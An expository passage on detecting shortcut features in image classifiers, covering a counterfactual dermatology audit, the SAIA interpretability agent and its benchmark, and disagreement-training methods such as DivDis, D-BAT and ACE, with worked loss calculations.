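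Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which version was which or which classifier it came from. They recorded which version looked more like melanoma and how the two differed. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. DeGrave and colleagues grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, which the dermatologists could still add to. The dermatologists took about half an hour to examine a set of twenty pairs.

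The most common difference was in the pigmentation of the lesion. The classifiers usually treated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do. The dermatologists also noted differences in the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots, grooves and pinkness. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. Darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict malignancy. This effect was most noticeable in SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin.

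The generator needed images and the classifier's outputs, but no diagnoses. DeGrave and colleagues used diagnoses to select melanomas and lesions that resemble them, and to measure accuracy. Someone with an unlabelled pool of similar lesions could therefore make the same counterfactuals, though with a less carefully selected pool, the counterfactuals might mainly show other kinds of difference. The dermatologists' annotations were essential, but the dermatologists only had to describe differences between images, not judge whether any lesion was cancerous.

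How often the dermatologists noted a difference doesn't measure how strongly it affects a classifier, because it also depends on how many images the feature applies to, which changes the generator can easily make, and what people notice. DeGrave and colleagues tested one feature directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images with a fixed formula. Making the images pinker changed the classifiers' outputs in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested. The dermatologists had noted pinker skin most often in SIIM-ISIC's pairs (42% of them), but the largest change from any colour shift was in DeepDerm's output, which fell by 0.17.

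### An agent that designs its own tests

A person chose the colour shift in that experiment. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, a system that uses a vision-language model to design and run experiments that answer questions about another model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) extended it into SAIA, which looks for features that raise or lower a classifier's score for a particular object and then checks its own conclusion.

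SAIA writes short Python programs that combine six actions:

- run the classifier on an image and read its score
- retrieve the highest-scoring images from a fixed collection, such as ImageNet
- generate new images from a text description
- edit existing images according to an instruction
- summarise in words what several images have in common
- display images, scores and notes in a log that it can consult later

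SAIA usually has to start from the highest-scoring images, because it has no list of candidate features. It proposes several explanations for the scores, tests them by generating or editing images, and revises them after seeing the results, until it settles on a description. The instructions for the editing tool advise against commands such as "remove" and recommend "replace ... with ...", presumably because the editor follows replacement commands more reliably.

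A separate language model then receives SAIA's conclusion and writes descriptions of ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. All twenty are meant to contain the target object, but only the first ten have the suspected feature. An image generator makes the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise, it receives the images and their scores and starts another round of experiments.

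A poster by Li and colleagues illustrates this with a suit detector. SAIA first tested whether the detector scored black suits higher, then concluded that it relied on corporate settings. The self-check contradicted this, because some suits in corporate settings scored low and some elsewhere scored high. In the next round, SAIA compared camera angles and compared men with women, then concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. This time the scores matched the predictions. For example, men scored 0.75 and 0.65, and the other group scored 0.27 and 0.19.

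Li and colleagues limit SAIA to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four. If no conclusion passes the self-check, SAIA returns the one that came closest. The self-check needs no labels, since it only compares SAIA's predictions with the classifier's scores. A ten-round run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

### The benchmark of 130 models

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known reliances of 18 kinds. Some respond more strongly to objects of a certain colour or material, and others to objects in a certain setting, such as birds on a beach. Others respond to the age or gender of a person with the object. Still others reverse common stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men.

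Each model combines an ordinary object detector with a second detector for the built-in feature. If the object is absent, the model returns a random score between 0 and 0.1. If the object and the feature are both present, the model returns the object detector's score. If only the object is present, the model reduces that score by an amount that depends on a parameter α.

The paper is inconsistent about α. Its main text describes α as the factor that multiplies the score, so that α = 0.9 would lower it by only 10%, but also associates higher values with stronger reliance. The poster gives the formula

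score = (1 − α) × object detector's score.

A higher α therefore means stronger reliance on the feature. An object that would have scored 0.80 scores 0.08 without the feature when α = 0.9, and 0.40 when α = 0.5. The appendix is mostly consistent with this, as it describes accuracy collapsing as α rises, but one line contradicts it by labelling α = 1 as "no discount".

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives that do not revise their conclusions after a self-check. One describes the highest-scoring images without running experiments. Another works like MAIA, with the same tools and language model as SAIA. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the description that best predicts the classifier's scores. The main measure is the share of twenty newly generated images for which a description correctly predicts a high or low score. On this measure, SAIA generally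 improved from round to round and did better than all three alternatives at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

This measure closely resembles SAIA's self-check, so some improvement was likely. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing SAIA with the best of ten independent agents, chosen by the same measure. In a second, more independent test, GPT-4 was given the true reliance and two descriptions, and chose the description closer to it in meaning. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's description over each alternative's 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference.

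The advantage was clearer on ten extra models with two built-in features each. SAIA found both features in four of the five models that required both, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, and in one of the five where either feature was enough. The MAIA-style agent never found both. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it has found one feature. For a detector that preferred benches that were either wooden or on a beach, SAIA settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

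### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians at crossings

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to CLIP and to an autonomous-driving version of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. According to SAIA, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues then selected real photographs with and without the suspected features. The table gives average scores, which are on different scales for the two models.

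| Model and object | Suspected feature | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but for teachers the difference on real photographs is only 0.02. Whether that could change a classification depends on how closely other captions match the picture.

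The pedestrian result is larger but harder to interpret, because the feature the poster describes, "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", combines a pose with a place. The comparison also used different real photographs rather than edited versions of the same one, so pedestrians away from crossings may have been smaller or partly hidden. Replacing the crosswalk with plain road in the same photographs, without changing the pedestrians, would test the suspected feature more directly.

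### Newer agents

SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and nobody seems to have published results from rerunning the benchmark with a 2026 model. In related work, *AnyBottle* (2026) gives locally run vision-language models MAIA's tools for generating and editing images, and asks them to label concepts inside image classifiers. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can design contrasting texts to find the autoencoder feature for a given concept among more than 131,000 in a language model.

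Better language models should help with proposing explanations and planning experiments, but letting a model run its own experiments doesn't always improve the result. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the roles of components in language models. The agent did about as well as the same model did when given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request. They also found signs that Claude had memorised published findings for at least one of the six tasks and could guess others from superficial clues.

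Memorisation is less of a concern with SAIA's benchmark, because Li and colleagues built its models themselves. Guessing is still possible, since a language model may predict, without testing, that an apron detector responds more strongly to aprons worn by women. SAIA did worse on the models that reversed stereotypes, which is consistent with some guessing, although the image generator may also have rendered unusual combinations poorly. Its results on those models still improved over successive rounds, so the experiments helped.

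### Edits that change more than one thing

An edit may change more than the suspected feature. *CausaLM* (2020), which measures the effects of concepts in text, states the assumption that one concept can be changed while all the others stay the same. Real edits often violate this assumption. Replacing a crosswalk may also alter the lighting, and rewriting a sentence to remove "never" may change its length. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits cannot hold every other property fixed. They often removed several patterns at once, so they treat the measured effect as an upper limit on each pattern's contribution.

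Sometimes it is impossible to tell which feature has changed in an edited image. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the darker skin in their counterfactuals showed a darker skin tone or dimmer light. Reliance on either would be worrying in a medical classifier, but the remedies differ.

Edits are still useful despite these problems, provided they are checked. A fixed formula is preferable where one exists, as with the colour shift, because anyone can see exactly what it changes. For other edits, a person can inspect a sample. In Ravuru and Srivastava's audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label, which confirms that those edits kept the meaning but not that they left everything else unchanged. A control edit would also help. If replacing one patch of road with another changes the pedestrian score as much as replacing the crosswalk does, the editing itself is probably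 causing the change.

Some newer generators are designed to change one concept at a time. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes several of them, and notes that slow generation and poor image quality have limited the use of counterfactuals for repairing classifiers.

Image generators can also add features that nobody requested. When Li and colleagues asked for a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always produced a man. They then tested SAIA on a tie detector that relied on the presence of men, altering SAIA's requests so that between 0% and 100% of the people requested were men. SAIA found the right answer at every setting, but needed more rounds when most of the people requested were men. In another experiment, they replaced half of SAIA's requests with blank ones. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, and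 sometimes edited a real photograph instead. These results are encouraging, but a subtle change, such as different lighting whenever the generator adds a classroom, would be harder to detect than an ignored request.

### Generated images and real ones

A classifier may also respond differently to generated images than to photographs. The generator might leave faint traces that affect the score, or produce tanks that look like toys. Editing real photographs reduces this problem. So does comparing two generated versions of the same image, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Neither method removes it completely, because an edit can leave different traces in the two versions.

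The best safeguard is checking the result on real images. In the comparisons for CLIP and YOLOv8, generated images gave the right direction for each effect but were a poor guide to its size. From generated to real images, the difference shrank from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses, but doubled from 0.21 to 0.42 for pedestrians. An unlabelled pool can supply real photographs to edit, and conflict examples if it contains any.

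### Built-in reliances and natural ones

SAIA's success on the 130 models may overstate how well it would find features that a classifier learned to rely on in training. Most of the built-in features come from a detector that follows a text description, so they are easy to put into words. At α = 0.9, the score also drops by nine tenths when the feature is missing. A classifier may rely less strongly on a feature it learned in training, or may rely on several features together. SAIA scored lower at α = 0.5 and did poorly on models that accepted either of two features, which suggests that both differences would make the features harder to find.

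The benchmark also includes only models with a built-in reliance, and SAIA is instructed to find biases, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often SAIA would report a bias that isn't there. Ravuru and Srivastava's review classifiers provide a closer test, but with a different method, and nobody had independently established that those classifiers used no shortcuts.

The findings on CLIP and YOLOv8 partly answer the objection, since nobody built those reliances in. The skin-lesion audit answers it better because it found reliances in classifiers that were already in use, and the colour shift confirmed one of them on thousands of real images. But the audit required two dermatologists and a separate generator for each classifier and collection, and each generator took between a week and a month to train. Nobody has a complete list of the features any of these classifiers relies on, so nobody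 can count how many either method missed.

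## Training a second classifier to find features the first one ignored

Editing photographs can show that a tank detector relies on brightness, but not that the presence of a tank would have fitted its labels equally well. Finding that out requires a second classifier that fits the same labels using a different feature. Retraining the same network with a new random seed will often not produce one, because simplicity bias tends to make the network rely on brightness again.

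*Disagreement training* also requires the new classifier to give different answers from the first one on an unlabelled pool, while still matching the labels. A second brightness detector would fail because it would give the same answers as the first for dark tanks and bright forests, whereas a tank detector would give different ones. Nobody has to know the right answers for the pool or think of tanks in advance.

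Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI illustrated the goal with two sets of pictures, one of cows on grass and one of camels on sand. The goal is to train two classifiers that both separate the sets, one by telling cows from camels and the other by telling grass from sand, without anyone labelling the animals or backgrounds. In a similar example with huskies and lions, Armstrong proposed giving the algorithm many other unlabelled images, so that it could identify their main features and then train a different classifier on each.

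The three best-developed algorithms, DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, train classifiers directly, without first listing the features. Their loss (a number that training is meant to minimise) has two main parts. One measures errors on the labelled set, and the other measures how far the classifiers fall short of the desired kind of disagreement on the pool. The algorithms differ mainly in the second part.

It can be calculated by hand for a very small invented pool. The table gives the probability of "tank" from two classifiers, one that relies on brightness and one that relies on tanks.

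| Picture in the pool | First classifier (p₁) | Second classifier (p₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, with a tank | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bright, no tank | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dark, with a tank | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dark, no tank | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This is the pair that the algorithms should find, so it should have a low loss. All logarithms below are natural logarithms.

### DivDis: answers that reveal nothing about each other

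DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", is the method of Lee and colleagues. It trains several *heads* together, which are output layers on a shared network that each make their own prediction. A training step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of labelled inputs through the network and compute each head's error. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the head gives the correct label.
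2. Run a batch from the unlabelled pool and compute the mutual information between each pair of heads.
3. Compare how often each head predicts each category on the pool with an expected share.
4. Adjust the heads and the shared network to reduce a weighted sum of the three results.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

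The sum runs over all pairs of predictions (a, b). P(a, b) is how often the first head predicts a while the second predicts b. P(a) is how often the first head predicts a overall, and P(b) is how often the second predicts b overall. If the two heads' predictions are statistically independent, P(a, b) = P(a)P(b) and the mutual information is zero.

The probability that both heads predict "tank" is the average of p₁ × p₂ over the four pictures, which is (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.25. Each head's average probability for "tank" is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 is also 0.25. The joint probability also equals the product of the heads' average probabilities for the other three combinations, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value.

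If the second head copied the first, there would be a 0.41 probability that both answer "tank" and a 0.41 probability that both answer "no tank". The heads would disagree in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.09. The loss would then be 0.82 log(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 log(0.09/0.25) = 0.22.

Rewarding the heads for giving different outputs would not ensure that they use different features. Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every input but use the same feature. A head that outputs "no tank" for bright pictures and "tank" for dark ones still uses brightness. Mutual information detects this because one head's output can be predicted from the other's. Replacing the copy with its opposite only swaps the 0.41s and the 0.09s, so the loss is still 0.22.

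Independence has its own loophole. A head that answers "tank" for the whole pool reveals nothing about any other head, so its mutual information with them is zero. Such a head could still fit the labels if the pool looked different from the labelled set, for instance because another camera took the pictures. Step 3 guards against this by computing

Σ P(a) log [ P(a) / Q(a) ],

where P(a) is how often the head gives answer a on the pool and Q(a) is the expected share. If half the pool should contain tanks, a head that gives every picture a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The user has to choose Q. Lee and colleagues suggest using the shares in the labelled set if the pool is likely to have similar ones.

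Each step takes about twice as much time and memory as ordinary training because it processes two batches. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a simple problem whose inputs were points on a plane. The labelled points came from two opposite quadrants, and the unlabelled pool covered all four. The heads first learned to fit the labels, then came to rely on different features. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads instead, the heads' straight boundaries spanned the range consistent with the labels.

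DivDis trains a new network, so it does not directly explain an existing one. Someone with an old tank detector would have to run both the detector and the new heads on the unlabelled pool. If one head gives nearly the same answers as the detector, the other heads may use features the detector ignored.

### D-BAT: disagreeing with a finished classifier

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, start from a finished classifier instead. Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), leaves the first classifier unchanged and trains a second network to minimise

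error on the labelled set + α × average of A(x) over the pool.

The weight α sets the importance of disagreement, and A(x) measures agreement on input x:

A(x) = −log [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the classifiers would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its predicted probabilities. When they confidently agree, this probability is close to zero, so A(x) is large.

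For the bright tank and the dark forest, the expression is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so A = 1.71. For the bright forest and the dark tank, it is 0.82, so A = 0.20. The average A is 0.96, compared with 1.71 for a copy of the first classifier.

The opposite of the first classifier has an even lower average, 0.20, because D-BAT rewards any disagreement, so it has to be ruled out using the labels. On a labelled set of bright tanks and dark forests, the opposite classifier gives each correct label a probability of 0.1, for an error of 2.30, compared with 0.11 for the tank detector. With these numbers, the opposite classifier has the lower total loss only if α is above about 2.9. When Daniels and colleagues ran D-BAT for comparison with ACE, they used weights of at most 0.3.

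Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method by asking how wrong the first classifier could be on the pool. They assume that some ideal classifier fits both the labelled set and the correct answers on the pool. It is unknown, but it must be among the classifiers that fit the labelled set. The first classifier's error on the pool therefore can't exceed its disagreement with whichever of these classifiers differs from it most there, which is the one D-BAT searches for.

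On a balanced pool, the rule that requires both features disagrees with "is bright" only on bright forests, and the rule that accepts either feature disagrees with it only on dark tanks. "Contains a tank" disagrees with "is bright" on both groups, so maximizing disagreement favours the tank rule.

The pool can also contain objects that the classifier isn't meant to sort. Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate this with a bird classifier that recognises the African crowned crane by a simple feature that also appears in a picture of a porcupine. A second classifier that has to disagree with the first about the porcupine can't rely on that feature, so it would have to use another, such as the crane's beak or the red pouch on its throat. When there are more than two categories, D-BAT treats the first classifier's top prediction as one category and groups all the others into a second.

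D-BAT suits someone who already has a trained classifier, because all it needs from that classifier is its probabilities on the pool. It does not need the network's weights, or its original training labels if another labelled set with the same correlation is available. Inputs have more influence on training when the first classifier is confident about them. If p₁ = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.5 whatever the second classifier predicts, so that input has no influence.

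The second classifier is a separate network, so unlike a new output layer on the first network, it can learn features that the first never encoded. Pagliardini and colleagues considered training both classifiers at once, but found the training unstable.

### ACE: disagreeing only where the heads already differ most

D-BAT penalises agreement on every picture in the pool, including bright tanks, on which a brightness detector and a tank detector should agree. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) selects some pictures for disagreement and ignores the rest. Like DivDis, it trains heads together on a shared network. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of the pool on which the features disagree. With two heads, each step works as follows:

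1. Compute both heads' errors on a batch of labelled inputs.
2. For every picture in a batch from the pool, compute p₁(1 − p₂), the probability that head 1 answers "tank" and head 2 "no tank". Select the k pictures with the highest values.
3. Select another k pictures by (1 − p₁)p₂, the probability of the reverse.
4. Treat these answers as labels. For the pictures from step 2, train head 1 towards "tank" and head 2 towards "no tank". For those from step 3, do the opposite.
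5. Adjust the network, then select again from the next batch.

The loss for a picture selected in step 2 is −log p₁ − log(1 − p₂). ACE averages this loss over the k pictures and adds the corresponding average for step 3. By default, each kind of conflict example gets half the lower bound, so with a bound of 50% and a pool of four pictures, k = 4 × 0.25 = 1.

For the four pictures in the order of the table, p₁(1 − p₂) is 0.09, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.09. ACE selects the bright forest, with a loss of −log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0.21. The reverse calculation selects the dark tank, also with a loss of 0.21, so the total is 0.42. If the second head gave the same outputs as the first, all four pictures would have the same value, 0.09. ACE would choose one arbitrarily for each group, and the total would be 2 × (−log 0.9 − log 0.1) = 4.82.

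The two heads start with different random weights, so they are rarely identical, and ACE amplifies the small differences between them. If one head gives a dark tank a slightly higher probability than the other does, training can turn that difference into a confident disagreement. The features that produce the disagreement may then change the answers on other dark tanks. Daniels and colleagues also raise the bound gradually from zero, so only the clearest disagreements count at first.

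In their image experiments, Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabelled pictures, so a bound of 10% selects only k = 3 pictures for each kind of conflict example. If the true mix rate were also 10%, more than a third of random batches would contain fewer than three examples of a given kind. In those batches, ACE would train the heads to disagree about at least one picture on which the features agree. This is a good reason to set the bound somewhat below the expected mix rate.

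Splitting the bound equally between the two kinds of conflict example works badly when one kind is much rarer. In a version of the hair-colour data that Daniels and colleagues used, one kind was 49 times as common as the other. For such data, they put all the disagreement probabilities into a single list and select the highest ones, regardless of kind. For the sensor-tampering benchmark, which contains only one kind of conflict example, they use only the half of the loss for that kind.

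ACE can also train more than two heads, but the number of groups grows quickly. Each head gives one of two answers, so *n* heads can disagree in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is 6 for three heads and 30 for five. The pool must contain enough examples from each group.

### What each method assumes about the pool

The next table shows the disagreement losses for four possible second classifiers. The first classifier follows brightness in every case. The DivDis figures include only the mutual information. Values can't be compared between columns because each method weights its loss differently.

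| Second classifier | Probabilities of "tank" | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.71 | 4.82 |
| Follows tanks | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Opposite of the first | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 1.60 |

Without the labels, none of the three losses scores the tank detector better than every other classifier. DivDis scores it the same as an undecided classifier, and ACE scores it the same as the opposite of the first classifier. D-BAT scores both the undecided classifier and the opposite one better than the tank detector. All three methods therefore need the labelled set to exclude classifiers that are wrong or undecided about bright tanks and dark forests.

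The ranking also changes with the mix rate. The following table uses the same brightness and tank detectors, with the same probabilities, but varies the share of conflict examples. It assumes that both kinds of conflict example are equally common, and that half the examples in the pool are bright and half contain a tank.

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 10% | ACE, bound 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
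| 10% | 0.14 | 1.56 | 0.42 | 3.94 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 1.34 | 0.42 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

DivDis gives this pair its best score at a mix rate of 50%, where brightness is unrelated to whether there is a tank. Aligned AI also found that DivDis tends to work best around 50%. D-BAT's best score comes at 100%, where every dark picture has a tank and no bright one does. ACE's score is the same at every mix rate at or above the bound. With a bound of 50% and a mix rate of 10%, the features agree on most of the pictures ACE selects, and the correct pair has a high loss.

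Daniels and colleagues express this difference in terms of *proper scoring*. A loss is proper if no other answer can score better than the true one. Here, the true answer is a pair of heads that follow the two features with complete certainty. For two heads, Daniels and colleagues prove that:

- DivDis is proper only if the features are independent in the pool. If a fraction a of the pool is bright and a fraction b contains a tank, the mix rate must be a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. This is 50% if both fractions are a half, but 32% if both are a fifth.
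- D-BAT is proper only if the mix rate is 100%.
- ACE is proper if its lower bound for each kind of conflict example is no higher than the true share.

The proof for ACE starts with two heads that follow their features with certainty. They disagree with probability 1 on conflict examples and probability 0 on all other pictures. If the pool contains at least k conflict examples of each kind, ACE selects only those, and the heads already give the answers it assigns, so the loss is zero. If there are fewer than k of either kind, ACE also has to select a picture on which the heads agree, so the loss is above zero.

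Being proper is a fairly weak guarantee, because other answers may score equally well. Under ACE, for example, the tank detector ties with the opposite of the first classifier. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training with no disagreement term is also proper, although it does nothing to separate the features.

It also matters less that the loss is not proper if the pool's bright tanks look like the labelled ones. Any classifier that fits the labels will then classify them as tanks. D-BAT penalises this agreement, but a classifier that fits the labels can avoid much of the penalty only by becoming less confident. The problem is more serious if the pool looks different from the labelled set, because a flexible network could then use one rule for the labelled pictures and another for the pool. A loss that rewards too much disagreement would encourage this.

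In practice, ACE's assumption is the easiest to satisfy, because a lower bound requires less knowledge than an exact rate. Someone who expects about 20% conflict examples can set the bound at 10%, but ACE then learns from only part of the available disagreement. If whoever collects the data can control the mix rate, a balanced pool satisfies the assumptions of both DivDis and ACE.

### Boundaries that avoid the data

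The classifiers also differ in where they draw their boundaries. Suppose each picture is a point on a plane, with brightness on the horizontal axis and evidence of a tank on the vertical. The pool forms four clusters, one in each quadrant. The labelled set contains only the bright tanks at the top right and the dark forests at the bottom left.

Ordinary training tends to place the boundary as far as possible from the labelled examples. If both features are equally easy to learn, the boundary is a diagonal line through the two unlabelled clusters. This classifier relies on both brightness and tanks, and makes low-confidence predictions on the conflict examples.

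ACE treats its selected answers as firm labels, so a head can reduce its loss by moving its boundary away from the selected pictures, which makes it more confident about them. One head's boundary then rotates towards the vertical and separates bright from dark, while the other's rotates towards the horizontal and separates tanks from forests, and both end up in the gaps between clusters. Daniels and colleagues argue that DivDis lacks this tendency because nothing in its loss rewards confidence. The undecided classifier in the table illustrates this.

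They also argue that D-BAT has trouble when neither feature is much easier to learn. The first classifier may then follow the diagonal, and a second classifier that disagrees with it may not follow either feature. D-BAT works better when simplicity bias is strong enough to make the first classifier follow a single feature.

The preference for gaps helps only if the features people care about have gaps. Daniels and colleagues support this assumption with the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, which is roughly the idea that the world divides into categories that many different learners would discover. The presence of a tank probably produces a gap, since most pictures either clearly contain a tank or clearly don't. Brightness may not, because a large collection will include photographs of intermediate brightness, such as those taken at dusk or under thin cloud. For their two-dimensional test,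 Daniels and colleagues replaced Lee and colleagues' evenly spread points with four tight clusters. These clusters fit the assumption well, so the test doesn't show what happens when the assumption is wrong.

### Methods that need no separate pool

A suitable pool is not always available, and some researchers have tried to train diverse classifiers without one. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, Teney and colleagues (2021) train several classifiers on the activations of a fixed, pretrained network and constrain the classifiers' gradients to be orthogonal. A classifier's gradient lists how fast its output changes with each activation. Two gradients g₁ and g₂ are orthogonal if their dot product, g₁ · g₂, is zero.

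For example, suppose one activation represents brightness and another represents tanks. A brightness detector might have the gradient (4, 0). The dot product of that gradient with an identical copy's is 4 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 16, while its dot product with a tank detector's gradient of (0, 4) is 0. Researchers can compute the dot product on the labelled pictures alone, because the gradients can differ even where the classifiers give the same answers.

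However, classifiers with different gradients can still rely on the same feature. Suppose one activation measures brightness in the left half of a picture and another measures it in the right half. Two classifiers that used one each would have orthogonal gradients, but both would rely on brightness. Running them on an unlabelled pool would reveal this, because they would give the same answers for most dark tanks. Pagliardini and colleagues also object that the method can't recover a feature that the pretrained network has discarded, and add that D-BAT needs far fewer classifiers to find the harder feature.

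Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, keep D-BAT's agreement loss but apply it to difficult training examples. Each example n in a batch has the weight

wₙ = Lₙ / (average L in the batch)²,

where Lₙ is the classifiers' combined error on that example. Suppose the errors in a batch of four are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4. The average is 1, so the weights equal the errors, and the difficult example dominates. Later in training, all the errors might be a quarter as large. The average is then 0.25, and the weights are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 13.6. Disagreement therefore matters more once the classifiers have learned the task.

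Two shortcuts make the method fast enough for ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures. It compares one random pair of classifiers per batch, instead of all 1,225 pairs that 50 classifiers form, and it trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network. Rubinstein and colleagues tested the classifiers on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Averaging the predictions of 50 diversified classifiers gave an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 45.8% for 50 classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary photographs, the diversified classifiers were slightly less accurate, at 83.6% compared with 85.5%.

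These results show that disagreement can improve a group's combined answer, but they do not show that any classifier in the group found a neglected feature. The best single classifier in the diversified group scored 45.8% on the renditions, barely above the 45.2% scored by the best in the ordinary group. In a group of five that Rubinstein and colleagues selected for detecting corrupted images, the classifiers gave an average of 5.00 different answers even for ordinary photographs, so at most one could have been right about each photograph.

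Difficult training examples are also a poor substitute for an unlabelled pool when the correlation is complete. They may include blurred tanks or unusual forests, but no dark photos of tanks. Brightness and the presence of a tank imply the same label for every training example, so two classifiers can disagree about an example only if at least one of them gets its label wrong.

### Searching for variants of a trained network

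Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, avoid retraining by searching for variants of a trained network that are nearly as accurate but give different answers. They call the collection of such models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It is close to what Lee and colleagues call the near-optimal set.

The network's weights stay fixed. At several points in the network, Eerlings and colleagues replace each activation h with

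γh + β,

where γ lies between 0 and 2 and β between −1 and 1. A short list of numbers, z, determines every γ and β in the network through fixed random formulas. When z contains only zeros, γ = 1 and β = 0, which gives the original network. Any other z amplifies some activations and weakens others.

The search starts with a random sample of lists. It scores the variant that each one produces, then draws the next sample from the region around the best ones. The score rewards disagreement with the original network, using both the share of inputs with different answers and the average difference in probabilities. It also includes the factor

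exp(−Δ² / 2ε²),

where Δ is the relative change in the training loss and ε is the user's tolerance. If the loss rises by exactly ε, the factor is 0.61, and if it rises by twice as much, 0.14. The search therefore favours accurate variants without rejecting the others outright.

On handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small colour photographs, Eerlings and colleagues found variants about as diverse as retrained networks, using less computation. The variants, like a new output layer, depend on what the original network already encodes.

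Eerlings and colleagues also measure disagreement on the training set. If brightness and tanks are completely correlated in that set, a brightness detector and a tank detector give the same outputs, so the score would not distinguish a tank detector from a copy of the original. Measuring disagreement on an unlabelled pool would be a simple change, because that part of the score uses no labels and the search needs no gradients.

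## How well disagreement training works, and when it fails

Researchers can test whether disagreement training finds a neglected feature only if they already know what that feature is. They therefore build datasets with two chosen features that are completely correlated in the labelled set but not in the unlabelled pool. After training, they measure how accurately the classifiers predict each feature on new inputs.

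### Test sets with two known features

The simplest test sets use pictures that join a digit to another image, like those on which Kirichenko and colleagues' networks relied only on the digit. The labelled set might pair every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck, while the unlabelled pool also contains 0s with trucks and 1s with cars, and the vehicle is the feature to recover. Researchers can set any mix rate by choosing how many pairs to swap. Other versions replace the vehicles with coats and dresses, or colour the digits so that every 1 is pink and every 5 is orange.

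Lee and colleagues made more realistic tests by deleting the exceptions from existing collections. They removed all 240 birds on the wrong background from the Waterbirds training images. The pool was the original validation set, which still had all four combinations of bird and background. They did the same with CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs annotated for 40 attributes. For one test, they chose wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the shortcut, then removed the two rarer combinations. Later papers used hair colour and gender instead, with only blond women and dark-haired men in the labelled set. In a text version, sentence pairs contain a word such as "never" if and only if one sentence contradicts the other.

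HappyFaces is Aligned AI's collection of faces with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. By design, the expression and the word are completely correlated in the labelled images. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, and its score is their average accuracy over the four combinations of expression and word. Two copies of a perfect word classifier would score 75%, because they would get every word right and half the expressions, so only scores above 75% are informative. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

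One reader objected that plain clustering could solve this task. An algorithm would sort the unlabelled faces into four groups by similarity. Two groups would match the labelled pictures, and the other two would contain the conflict examples. Labelling one of these two "happy" and the other "sad" would give one classifier, and swapping the labels would give the other.

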